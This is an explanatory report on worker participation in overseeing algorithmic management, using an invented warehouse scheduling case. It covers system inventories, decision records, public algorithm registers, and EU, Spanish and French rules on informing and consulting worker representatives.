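# Worker participation in overseeing algorithmic decisions, and auditable records of those decisions

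## Software that manages workers, and who has a say over it

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence, to do all or part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, scheduling shifts, scoring performance, influencing pay and sometimes dismissing workers. Food-delivery and ride-hailing companies were early users. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people who work through apps in the European Union at about 43 million. Conventional employers have since adopted algorithmic management too. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022) describes the same methods in factories, offices, hotels and warehouses. It treats them as a continuation of scientific management, the older practice of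 measuring and standardising each step of a job, but with far more data.

Workers in many countries have some legal say over the software that manages them, mostly through elected representatives or unions. How much influence this gives them depends partly on whether anyone can later reconstruct what the software did.

### One decision in a warehouse

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman picks orders in a warehouse, and her handheld scanner registers every item. On Sunday night the scoring software lowers her score because her picking rate fell below target on two days. The scheduling software offers shifts to high scorers first, so it gives her three shifts the following week instead of five. On Monday a supervisor approves the rota for her and sixty colleagues. She loses two days' pay, although nobody has disciplined her.

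To check this, she needs to know which days counted, what rate the scanner recorded, what the target was, and whether the data account for the hour when the conveyor wasn't moving. She also needs to know that the score affects her shifts, which her employer may never have mentioned. She must also be able to reach someone with the authority to change the result.

The works council, which workers elect, has less use for an individual worker's scan rate. Its members want to see the rule the system applies, and to know who set the target and when it last changed. They also want to know whether the employer brought the system to the council, and whether part-timers or people returning from sick leave lose shifts more often than everyone else.

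A labour inspector may arrive months later and cannot rely on anyone's memory. The inspector needs a decision record, which stores the inputs to one decision, the software version, its output, what the supervisor did with that output, and the effect on the shifts. The inspector also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record since.

Courts and regulators have already dealt with similar cases. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. As Simet and Bacciarelli point out, software of this kind can quietly punish collective action. A record that showed only the missed shift, and not the reason for it, would have made a striker look unreliable. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

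It is harder to establish how often such decisions are wrong. Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation for which Simet and Bacciarelli write, surveyed platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them (shut them out of the app) at least once, and nearly half of that group said they had later cleared themselves of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts, and what happens to Texas drivers may not apply to warehouse staff. Still, mistakes on anything like that scale would go unnoticed unless somebody re-examined the decisions.

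### Full automation, and the recommendation that a manager accepts

Baiocco and colleagues call management algorithmic when an organisation uses programmed procedures to coordinate its workers' labour. They follow the early management theorist Henri Fayol in dividing a manager's work into five functions, namely planning, staffing, commanding, coordinating and controlling. Software can support all five if someone can express the problem in numbers without much ambiguity.

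The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, defines algorithmic management more broadly. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* includes collecting data on workers, even if no program processes the data. A tracker in a delivery van therefore qualifies before anyone scores the driver. The tools need not use AI either. A fixed rule that gives shifts to the highest-scoring pickers first is algorithmic management, although a law on AI may not cover it.

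The degree of automation is harder to define. In the warehouse, software produced the score alone, while a person approved the rota. The supervisor formally decided the rota, but if the supervisor saw only a finished schedule and approved sixty-one lines of it in a minute, the software had in effect made the decision. A workable definition of an automated decision has to cover decisions that software makes alone and those that a person makes largely on the software's output, because otherwise an employer could avoid the definition by adding an approval button.

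In 2022 Baiocco and colleagues argued that management could not be fully automated, because that would require a general AI that existed only in science fiction. That argument is now dated. They described even delivery platforms as using "conditional" automation, in which software handles the situations its designers foresaw and managers handle the rest.

Their point about planning has held up better. Before any worker gets a score, someone has chosen what to measure, what the target is and what happens to workers who miss it. One such choice produces thousands of individual decisions. If a picker successfully contests her own score, the target stays the same and will still apply to her colleagues the next week. That is the practical argument for giving workers a say as a group, in addition to their individual rights.

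### How widely employers use it

The best comparative figures come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, first published in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Mid-level managers answered for their firms about 15 specific uses of algorithmic management: four that instruct workers (such as allocating schedules), seven that monitor them (such as tracking work speed or location), and four that evaluate them (such as sanctioning poor performance).

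In the United States, 90% of managers reported at least one of the 15 tools, compared with 40% in Japan and an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which differed little from one another. The countries differed more in the number of tools per firm. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers reported ten or more, while European firms most often had between three and five.

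European employers also seem warier of software that evaluates, rewards or sanctions workers. In the four countries, 69% of firms used software to instruct workers and 67% to monitor them, but only 35% used it to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% had tools that reward good performance and 14% had tools that sanction poor performance. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition. A firm with only an electronic timesheet could count as a user, so the 79% figure is weak evidence of how many Europeans have a score like the picker's.

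The European Commission published a newer figure on 14 October 2026, from a Flash Eurobarometer, one of its short opinion polls. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap (somewhat larger than medium-sized) companies in the poll used AI or algorithmic management, and another 21% planned to. The poll combined the two technologies in one question, and the most common use, at 47%, was customer service, which need not involve managing anyone. The figure was 36% for monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling.

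The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports those figures as shares of the companies that already use such tools. If that is right, roughly 15% of all companies polled monitor performance this way. The gap between 42% and the OECD's 79% therefore reflects different firms and questions, and is not evidence of a decline.

In the same poll, about 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. But employers were describing themselves, and the poll does not show whether managers weigh a recommendation before approving it. The warehouse supervisor who approves sixty-one lines at once would count as a person taking decisions. Of the companies polled, 49% said they did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff.

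Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports that 77% of Europeans polled in April and May 2024 supported involving workers in the design and adoption of technology, and 74% supported a ban on fully automated decisions. However, "involving" workers can mean very different things.

### Four degrees of influence

Workers take part through two kinds of representatives, works councils and trade unions. The employees of a workplace or company elect a works council, whose rights are set by law. A trade union is an association that workers choose to join, often across many employers. It mainly bargains with employers, and its members can strike as a last resort. Some countries have only one of the two. The United States, for example, where the OECD found the heaviest use of these tools, has no statutory works councils.

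These representatives can have four degrees of influence, which are easiest to tell apart by what each leaves the employer free to do.

| Degree | What the workers' side obtains | What the employer may still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Notice that a system exists or is coming, and an account of what it does | Anything it planned, once it has given notice |
| Consultation | Information, and a hearing for its views | Go ahead after hearing the objections |
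| Co-determination | A joint decision on the subjects that the law lists | Prepare and propose; on a listed subject it may not act without the works council's agreement or a ruling that replaces it |
| Collective bargaining | Whatever terms a trade union can win in an agreement | Decide what the agreement leaves open or, if talks fail, whatever other law allows |

The rows are only roughly in order of strength. Co-determination gives a works council something close to a veto, but only over the listed subjects, and councils often trade this power for a works agreement, a binding written contract with the employer. Bargaining can cover almost any subject, including the picking target, but a weak union may gain nothing.

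Consultation is the degree of participation that firms report most readily. Almost two-thirds of the firms in the OECD survey had consulted workers or their representatives as a way of governing these tools. But Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence, because the employer has already bought it and settled its design. They want collective bargaining to cover both the design and the introduction of these systems. An employer might object that bargaining over every update could stall routine software maintenance, but this is much less of a concern if the duty to agree covers only targets and how scores affect shifts.

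### Three EU laws and their dates

Three EU laws apply to this software, but none covers all of it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the processing of personal data since 25 May 2018, in any sector and with any technology, so it covers a score attached to a named picker.

The AI Act of 2024 covers only systems that meet its definition of AI. It imposes extra duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to hire and manage people. Those duties are divided between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, here the employer. In July 2026, legislators postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if someone substantially modifies it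 afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that buys scoring software in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties applying, as long as nobody substantially modifies it.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through digital labour platforms, such as riders and drivers. Unlike the two regulations, it takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). A day before it, Simet and Bacciarelli counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by the countries under which Haász (2026) filed *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.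 Eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft. Commission vice-president Roxana Mînzatu urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

The directive does not protect the picker, an ordinary warehouse employee. The GDPR protects her data. The AI Act may one day cover the software that scores her, but it may never cover a scheduler that only sorts names by score. Aloisi and De Stefano add that an employer can fully comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. They hope that a further law, the Quality Jobs Act, will close the gap across all sectors. At the end of November, Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December.

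### Why participation and records need each other

Suppose the warehouse consults its works council properly but keeps no history of scores. In spring the council objects that illness might lower scores, and management promises that sick days will not count. By autumn several pickers suspect that sick days do count. The council can collect their accounts and management can produce the manual, but neither can show what the software did in September, because each week's score overwrites the last.

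Suppose instead that the vendor keeps every score, software version and supervisor's click, but nobody outside the company's IT department may open the file. Every line of the file could show a breach of the promise about sick days, and there would be no consequence. Managers are not a dependable substitute for outside readers. Among managers in the OECD survey who used such tools, 28% reported that accountability for a wrong decision was unclear, and 27% that they could not follow the software's logic.

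Participation also affects what gets recorded. Without worker input, an employer and its vendor will store what they need to run the warehouse, which may not include the reason for an absence. Representatives who take part before the system launches can ask for that reason to be recorded, and a riders' union would have good cause to do so after the Bologna ruling.

Keeping fuller records also has a real downside for the workers they describe. The OECD also surveyed workers in finance and manufacturing about data collection by AI at work. In finance, 62% said that it increased the pressure on them to perform, and 58% worried that their employer was collecting too much data; in manufacturing, the shares were 56% and 54%. A demand for fuller records can therefore look like a demand for more surveillance. But a decision record need only preserve the data the software already used, so it requires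 no new measurement of the worker. Storing that data has its own risks, and worker representatives can negotiate how long the employer keeps it and who may see it.

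## Inventories of systems and the decisions they make

A works council cannot negotiate over records from software it does not know about, so it first needs an inventory of the systems in use and the kinds of decision each one makes or influences. Most employers already have a similar list, which the IT department keeps for licensing and security. In the warehouse, that list would have one line for the scheduler, with the supplier's name and a renewal date.

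An inventory that lists a scheduling product as a single item is of little use to a picker who lost two shifts. The same product may offer weekly shifts, approve swaps between colleagues, choose whom to call in when someone is ill, and report late arrivals to the personnel department. These functions use different data and affect workers in different ways. The works council might welcome automatic swaps and object to the lateness reports, but it can't easily do both if the employer presents the product as one item. It is therefore more useful for the inventory to have a separate entry for each type of decision a system makes.

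A single inventory entry can cover decisions whose overrides are checked in different ways. For example, an entry in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes a parole system that recommends how severely to respond when someone breaks the conditions of parole, and whether to discharge someone from parole. Agents can override both recommendations. The corrections department monitors overrides of the first through a dedicated report, but relies on later case reviews for the second.

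One output can also affect several decisions. California's corrections department scores prisoners from 1 to 5 on their risk of a new felony arrest. The score affects who gets priority for education, a 5 excludes a person from some re-entry programmes, and the parole system uses the score too. The picking score could also gain new uses. If management starts to base bonuses on it next year, a list of products will not show the change.

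### Building the list

Purchasing records are the easiest place to start, and they can reveal tools that staff fail to report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audited the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that the IRS's AI inventory left out several tools that officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. A search of the contracts should have found them, but it would miss free tools and features that a supplier adds to software the employer already pays for.

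Login records and lists of software accounts fill part of the gap because they show which products people open, but they don't show which features are on. Someone has to check each product's settings for that. Federal agencies effectively have to do this, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, requires them to list AI embedded in other software. The California Science Center withdrew a camera system from the state's inventory after its managers confirmed that the automated features were off. That is a fair reason, but one click or update can turn the features back on. An employer would do better to keep the entry, mark it "off" and date the last check.

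The next step is to trace each scan from the picker's scanner into the score and then into the rota. This brings in tools that seem only to collect information. The Communications Workers of America, a US union, separates systems that make or assist employment decisions from monitoring systems whose data may serve such decisions later in its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*. An inventory needs both kinds, since connecting a monitoring system to a decision system may take only an afternoon. But tracing data between systems misses what people copy by hand, as when a supervisor pastes three workers' attendance figures into a chatbot and asks which of them deserves a warning.

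Only interviews are likely to find that, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is put. Managers asked "Do you use AI?" are likely to say no. It is better to ask them to go through the last rota, the last warning and the last refused leave request, and to say what was on the screen each time. Managers who used a chatbot against company policy have a reason to keep quiet, so the employer may have to promise not to punish a first disclosure. Pickers are worth interviewing too, because they may have noticed that shifts follow scores long before anyone at head office wrote it down.

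The inventory also has to list the decisions each system makes. A works council can discuss an entry such as "sets the order in which pickers receive shift offers", but "workforce optimisation" is too vague. Decisions not to offer something, such as a shift, are easy to overlook.

Each decision also needs a rating for its effect on pay, hours, job security and health. The department that wanted the tool has an incentive to rate the effect low, so worker representatives should give their own rating, and the entry should show any disagreement. The rating should ignore how much a human is involved, which belongs in a separate field. Otherwise a dismissal would seem minor just because a person has to click a button to approve it.

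The owner of an entry should be a manager who can change the system's settings or switch it off, but that isn't always possible. California's corrections department cannot alter an automated risk score, and a prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. Employers who buy background checks or ratings may have the same problem, and their entries should at least name whoever can correct the data.

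Keeping the list current is probably the hardest part. In November 2022 the IRS began work on a system to identify possible insider threats among users of its computer systems, who presumably include its own staff, but the system did not enter the inventory until June 2025. Another 43 uses had started before the agency first published an inventory in August 2022 but did not reach its internal list until 2023 or later. A yearly survey will always lag like this. It is safer to require the owner to update the list before anyone can approve a purchase, switch on a feature or change a target. Suppliers can still change a hosted product overnight, so the employer needs a contract that requires them to give notice.

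### One entry, filled in

Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, a policy blueprint from Oxford, proposes that employers disclose the decisions each system takes or supports, its inputs, the extent of human involvement and the name of any outside supplier. He wants worker representatives to receive all of this on an ongoing basis. An inventory can hold most of it, along with some administrative fields. For the invented warehouse, the entry for weekly shift offers might look like this:

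| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and decision type | Scheduler; order in which pickers receive offers of weekly shifts |
| Purpose | Staff each shift to match forecast orders |
| People affected | 61 pickers, 22 of them part-time |
| Effect on workers | High, because it changes hours and pay (management's rating: medium) |
| Data used | Availability, contracted hours, training, weekly picking score |
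| Supplier and version | Outside supplier; version 4.2, in use since 1 June 2026 |
| Degree of automation | Software drafts the whole rota; a person approves it |
| Human reviewer | Shift supervisor, who may change single lines |
| Owner | Head of operations |
| Date of consultation | 9 February 2026, on version 4.1; none on the use of scores, new in version 4.2 |
| Where records are kept, and for how long | Supplier's servers; approved rotas for 24 months, scores overwritten weekly |
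| Last checked | 1 September 2026 |

Readers need no technical knowledge to find two problems in this inventory. The employer consulted the council before the scheduler began using scores, and it keeps the rotas for two years but not the scores that explain them. Without those scores, the record of any single decision will be incomplete.

The other entries for the same product would differ. The software might approve shift swaps with no human involved, and the worst outcome for a worker would be a refused swap. A personnel officer might read every lateness report, but those reports can lead to dismissal. An employer who listed only fully automated decisions would therefore include the shift swaps and omit the dismissals.

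### Public registers in 2026

Private employers rarely publish their inventories, so the best evidence of how they fail comes from governments, whose registers mostly cover software that affects the public. The counts below come from the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Designing transparency for government AI* (an article on the OECD's AI policy site), GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and the California Department of Technology.

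| Register | What belongs in it | Entries, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: Algorithm Register | High-risk AI and other "impactful" algorithms | 1,424 |
| United Kingdom: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public | 125 |
| United States: federal AI use case inventory | Uses of AI from development to retirement, outside defence and intelligence | 3,611 |
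| California: high-risk automated decision systems | Systems that assist or replace decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect | 6 in use, 1 in development, 1 discontinued |

Ranking these governments by their totals would be a mistake, because the American total includes projects that nobody has put to use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026) counts 1,818 that agencies had deployed or piloted. The growth of the American total is also uncertain. GovExec reports a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives the earlier total as 2,133, which makes the rise about 69%. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this reflected new reporting of research projects, without any major change in actual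 use (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

Letters to parliament from the Dutch government show gaps in its inventories of algorithms. In 2025 the Ministry of Finance reported that the tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms and had published 35 entries, some covering several algorithms. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had 19 entries across its organisations, but none for the core ministry or the national statistics office. Having no entries could mean that an organisation has nothing to list or that it hasn't looked yet. After members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, tabled several motions about slow progress, ministries promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. At least one ministry set a deadline of the end of 2026 for its other impactful algorithms, according to its letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025).

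The British standard is compulsory for central government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. This is government policy, and a minister confirmed in a parliamentary answer that no legislation requires it (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*). In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee (2025), which examines government spending for the House of Commons, said that progress on transparency was slow and that too few departments were reporting. The government then promised to publish records by the end of the year for every tool within scope that departments had identified as of March 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it did so. Because the promise covered only identified tools, keeping it does not show that every tool within scope has a record.

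Independent auditors have examined the American inventories most closely. GAO found that only five of the 20 agencies it reviewed had comprehensive information for fiscal year 2022. In June 2025, more than a quarter of the IRS's entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. Public inventories can also be shorter than internal ones, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 uses, while its internal inventory held 107. A works council that receives only its employer's public list could similarly miss more than half of the uses in the internal inventory.

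### California's answer of zero

In January 2025 the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2025) reported to legislators that state agencies used no high-risk automated systems. Of 204 agencies, 198 replied, and none reported using one.

The answer was wrong. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the corrections department had used COMPAS, a tool for assessing prisoners, for at least a decade. A fraud detection system at the state's employment department had paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020. Both departments were among the 198 that replied. A cost estimate also gave reason to doubt the answer. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislative staff had estimated that a proposal to assess such algorithms across the state government would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

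Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, two critics of the law behind the inventory, asked for the underlying data. In CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they describe receiving one spreadsheet that listed "no" for every agency in a column headed "Is ADS used" (ADS stands for automated decision system).

The second inventory, in June 2026, listed six systems in use, including COMPAS. The legal definition had not changed since the first. The department attributed the new result to examining agencies' answers more closely, including by meeting with them. However, six is better read as a minimum. The department describes interviewing agencies that reported a system, but no comparable check on those that answered "no". Copeland and Glaberson also name two systems that are still missing, one of which has led to cuts in home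 care for disabled people.

They also object to registers in principle. They argue that creating a register means accepting that agencies may adopt these systems, and that the bureaucracy built around it makes them normal. An employer could give its council a list of systems instead of real influence. But a council has to know that a system exists before it can try to stop it, so the objection seems stronger against registers with no power attached than against inventories in general.

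New York State has a law closer to what an employer's inventory would need. The LOADinG Act of December 2024, amended early in 2025, requires the state's IT office to maintain an inventory of AI systems and requires agencies to disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions. (New York City's rules on auditing hiring tools are separate.) Such disclosures can be poor, as the city's experience with police technology shows. Copeland and Glaberson report that the police department's inspector general and outside groups found the department using loopholes in a disclosure law and describing its tools vaguely.

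### How the definition decides what appears

A narrow definition of AI can leave an inventory empty even when officials report honestly. The US Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk (2026). For the first part of that period, its officials believed they had no AI uses to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). At the IRS, officials said that federal guidance covered every regression model (a statistical method for predicting one value from others) in 2023 but not in 2024, so a model could drop off the inventory even though the agency still used it in the same way.

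Systems that apply simple rules are the most important borderline case for workers. A California health agency withdrew its funding portal from the inventory partly because the portal determined eligibility without machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics. The Dutch register, by contrast, includes a decision tree built from ordinary business rules, which helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. If the warehouse scheduler only sorts names by score, it would probably be included under the Dutch approach but might well be left out under the Californian one.

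That matters because American labour advocates have adopted California's wording. In *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers*, a National Employment Law Project report, Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025) define a workplace automated decision system in almost the same terms, as a process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". They also observe that AI has no widely agreed definition, and that employers who advertise their use of it may be using older algorithms to rank and discipline workers. A union that borrows the definition would be wise to extend it to systems that apply fixed rules. Works councils and employers argue over the same point.

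How "decision" is defined can shorten a list just as much. US agencies must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" uses, where AI serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects. Agencies reported 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out, many on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, and that it is much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test suits the warehouse better, because a supervisor could always claim that the rota rested mainly on human judgement but could hardly deny that the score played a part.

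Broad definitions include so many systems that the important ones are hard to find. Only 12% of the federal uses are high-impact, roughly 430 of 3,611 entries. OMB tried to shorten the inventory by letting agencies report 20 common commercial uses collectively. Most are harmless, such as sorting email or unlocking a phone, but the list also includes software that logs and analyses the time people spend on tasks. This is routine office software to a budget office, but it may matter more to the people it times than any other system in their workplace. Agencies must still report such a tool individually if they judge it to be high-impact, so whether it gets its own entry depends on the disputed test for high impact.

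For an employer, a sensible inventory would include any software whose output contributes to a decision about workers, whether or not it uses AI. Entries would be sorted by their effect, with systems used for dismissals and pay listed before those used to book meeting rooms. The list would be longer than one limited to AI, but few people would need to read all of it.

### The EU database

The AI Act provides for a public EU database of high-risk systems. Before putting a system on the market, providers must register themselves and the system, and the entry gives the system's intended purpose, a brief description of its data and logic, and its instructions for use. In employment, the high-risk category covers AI for recruitment, for decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance.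 Adams-Prassl expects that algorithmic management systems will typically count as high-risk.

A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it falls into one of these categories, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, as a picking score does. Under the 2024 text, a provider that relies on the exception must still register the system. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in November 2025, so anyone relying on the duty should check whether the amended Act still includes it.

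A public authority must register its own use of a high-risk system, so a city council that uses software to score its refuse collectors would appear in the database. A private employer may register voluntarily but does not have to. Once the postponed high-risk rules take effect, the picker's works council could look up the scoring product and read its instructions. It would not learn from the database whether the warehouse uses the product, or whether the score affects shifts, bonuses or dismissals, so the works council would have to get that information from the employer.

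## The right to be informed and consulted before a system is introduced

In the European Union, an employer's general duty to inform worker representatives about algorithmic systems comes from Directive 2002/14/EC, a 2002 law that does not mention algorithms. It applies to companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on which threshold the member state chose. These employers must inform and consult representatives about decisions "likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation or in contractual relations".

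Informing and consulting are separate steps. The employer first gives the workers' representatives its information early enough for them to study it. The representatives can then meet the managers responsible, give an opinion and receive a reply with reasons. Both sides must aim for an agreement, but the employer may go ahead without one.

The duty to consult on a software change depends largely on whether the change is "substantial". The invented warehouse never consulted its council on version 4.2 of the scheduler, the first to use picking scores. Management could call this a routine update, while the council would point to the picker who went from five shifts to three. If they couldn't agree, a court would have to decide, probably long after the new version was in use. Newer laws are meant to avoid this dispute by naming automated systems as a reason to inform or consult.

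### Notice under the AI Act

From 2 December 2027, Article 26(7) of the AI Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) will require employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before putting a high-risk system into service or using it at the workplace. The duty applies even if the organisation of work stays the same. A shop with ten staff and no works council would still have to tell the affected workers directly.

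Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers that they "will be subject to the use of the high-risk AI ...", but does not entitle workers to know the picking target, the data behind the score or its effect on shifts. It also sets no minimum notice period, so a message on Friday about a system that starts on Monday would appear to comply, unless national law requires more. The form of the notice also depends on national rules and practice, where they exist.

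The European Commission's *Recital 92*, an explanatory paragraph from the start of the Act, states that existing duties to inform and consult remain in place, including those under the 2002 directive. The notice required by Article 26(7) is meant for workplaces where those duties do not apply. The Act also allows member states to keep or adopt rules that protect workers better.

An employer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Public authorities impose these fines, and a works council cannot use Article 26(7) to stop a system that management introduced without notice. However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, an employer must stop using a system and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow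 the instructions. Pickers who report injuries after a target rises might give their employer such a reason, but the employer decides whether they do.

The employer's duty to give notice also depends on how the supplier classifies its system. If the supplier correctly concludes that the system is not high-risk, the duty does not apply. The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, keep such systems in the EU database but simplify what the supplier must register. The supplier must still document its assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it. A works council that doubts the classification would probably have to persuade an authority to request the assessment.

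### What platforms must disclose and discuss

The Platform Work Directive is much more specific. Its main rules on information and consultation are in five articles.

| Article | What the platform must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Seek the views of workers and their representatives on the data protection impact assessment, and give representatives the result | During the assessment, which comes before the processing of data |
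| 9 | Explain its monitoring and decision systems in writing and in plain language | To representatives, before use; to workers, by their first working day; to both, before changes that affect working conditions and on request |
| 10 | Evaluate, with representatives involved, how the systems' decisions affect workers | At least every two years |
| 13 | Inform and consult representatives on decisions likely to introduce such systems or substantially change their use | Early enough for representatives to study the plan and respond |
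| 14 | Inform workers directly if they have no representatives | When it plans decisions of the same kind |

Under Article 9, a platform must disclose the categories of decision that its systems take or support, the main parameters and their relative importance. It must also disclose its grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. A rider could therefore learn that missed shifts reduce access to future ones, and roughly how much they count compared with customer ratings. Representatives receive comprehensive information, while individual workers first get a concise version covering the systems that directly affect them and can ask for the rest.

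The impact assessment in Article 8 is a written analysis of the risks that data processing poses to people, and of the measures against those risks. The GDPR also requires employers outside the platform economy to make one if the processing is likely to be high-risk. However, they need to seek workers' views only "where appropriate", which an employer might decide it is not, and they do not have to give the council the finished document. The directive treats automated monitoring and decision systems on platforms as high-risk in every case, and requires platforms to seek workers' views and give the assessment to workers' representatives. A council that sees the draft can correct factual errors, such as a claim that the system only uses data from paid hours.

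Article 10 extends the representatives' role beyond the launch. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or ending its use. This matters because some effects appear only after months of use. For example, a council could not have known in advance that part-timers would lose more shifts than full-timers.

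Representatives may also choose an expert if they need one to examine the plan and form an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. The directive does not require smaller platforms to pay, so representatives at a platform with 200 couriers might have to pay for the expert themselves.

Employment status creates a bigger gap. The information duties extend to self-employed people and their representatives, but Article 13 requires consultation only with representatives of workers who have an employment relationship. Haász points out that platforms typically treat the people who work through them as freelancers. Riders may therefore have to win a dispute about their status before a platform has to consult their representatives about a new scheduling system.

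Most of these rights still depend on national laws, and all but four member states missed the December 2026 deadline. According to Haász, about ten other states had completed public consultations or published work plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that about half of the countries without a law were debating one, and that France was still drafting its own.

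The delay matters because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. A rider in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot sue a platform for breaching Article 9, although the Commission can take the government to court. Implementation may also hurt workers. Stawiska reports that unions have warned of plans in other countries to weaken existing labour laws.

### Spain's right to the rules, and France's right to be heard

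Spain introduced a duty to explain algorithms in its 2021 "Rider Law", which is better known for presuming that delivery riders are employees. The duty applies to all employers whose workers have representatives. Under Article 64.4(d) of the Workers' Statute, a works council has the right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job.

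The word "algorithms" makes the article broader than the AI Act. A Spanish warehouse would have to explain a scheduler that only sorts pickers by score, even if nobody would call it AI. The council could ask how the software calculates the score and how low it must fall before a worker loses shifts. The article does not mention source code, which would be of little use to most councils.

The Spanish rule is weaker on timing. Article 64.4 requires information at appropriate intervals but does not say that it must come before the launch. Article 64.5 lets the council issue a report before the employer carries out a decision to introduce or revise systems for organising and monitoring work, or for setting bonuses. The council has 15 days to write the report after receiving the information. The picking score seems to fit this description, so a Spanish council would do well to rely on both provisions.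 The fine for ignoring the council's rights is normally at most 7,500 euros, which a large employer could treat as a minor cost.

French law puts more weight on the procedure. Companies with at least 50 employees must consult the social and economic committee, the employees' elected body, before they introduce new technologies. The Labour Code requires consultation before an employer decides to use tools that monitor employees' activity. Employers must also inform the committee before introducing or modifying automated personnel systems. In France, the employer would have to inform the committee before introducing version 4.2 of the warehouse scheduler, whether or not the change was substantial.

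The committee can appoint an expert when the employer introduces a new technology. The employer pays 80% of the fee and the committee pays the remaining 20% from its own budget. The committee's share may discourage unnecessary studies, but it could also stop a committee with little money from ordering a useful one.

The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives none, the law treats its silence as a negative opinion and the employer may proceed. The period starts only when the employer has provided the required information, so the two sides often argue about whether the information is complete.

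### The pilot that had already started

In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, decided a case about a company that had presented several new AI tools to its social and economic committee but started using them before the consultation was over. The company described this use as a pilot phase, and the committee asked the court to stop it.

On 14 February the judge ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation had ended, with a financial penalty for non-compliance. The decision depended mainly on whether a pilot counts as part of a tool's introduction. The judge saw this pilot as a first stage of implementation because the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part. The result might have been different for a limited experiment to prepare a proposal for the committee to examine.

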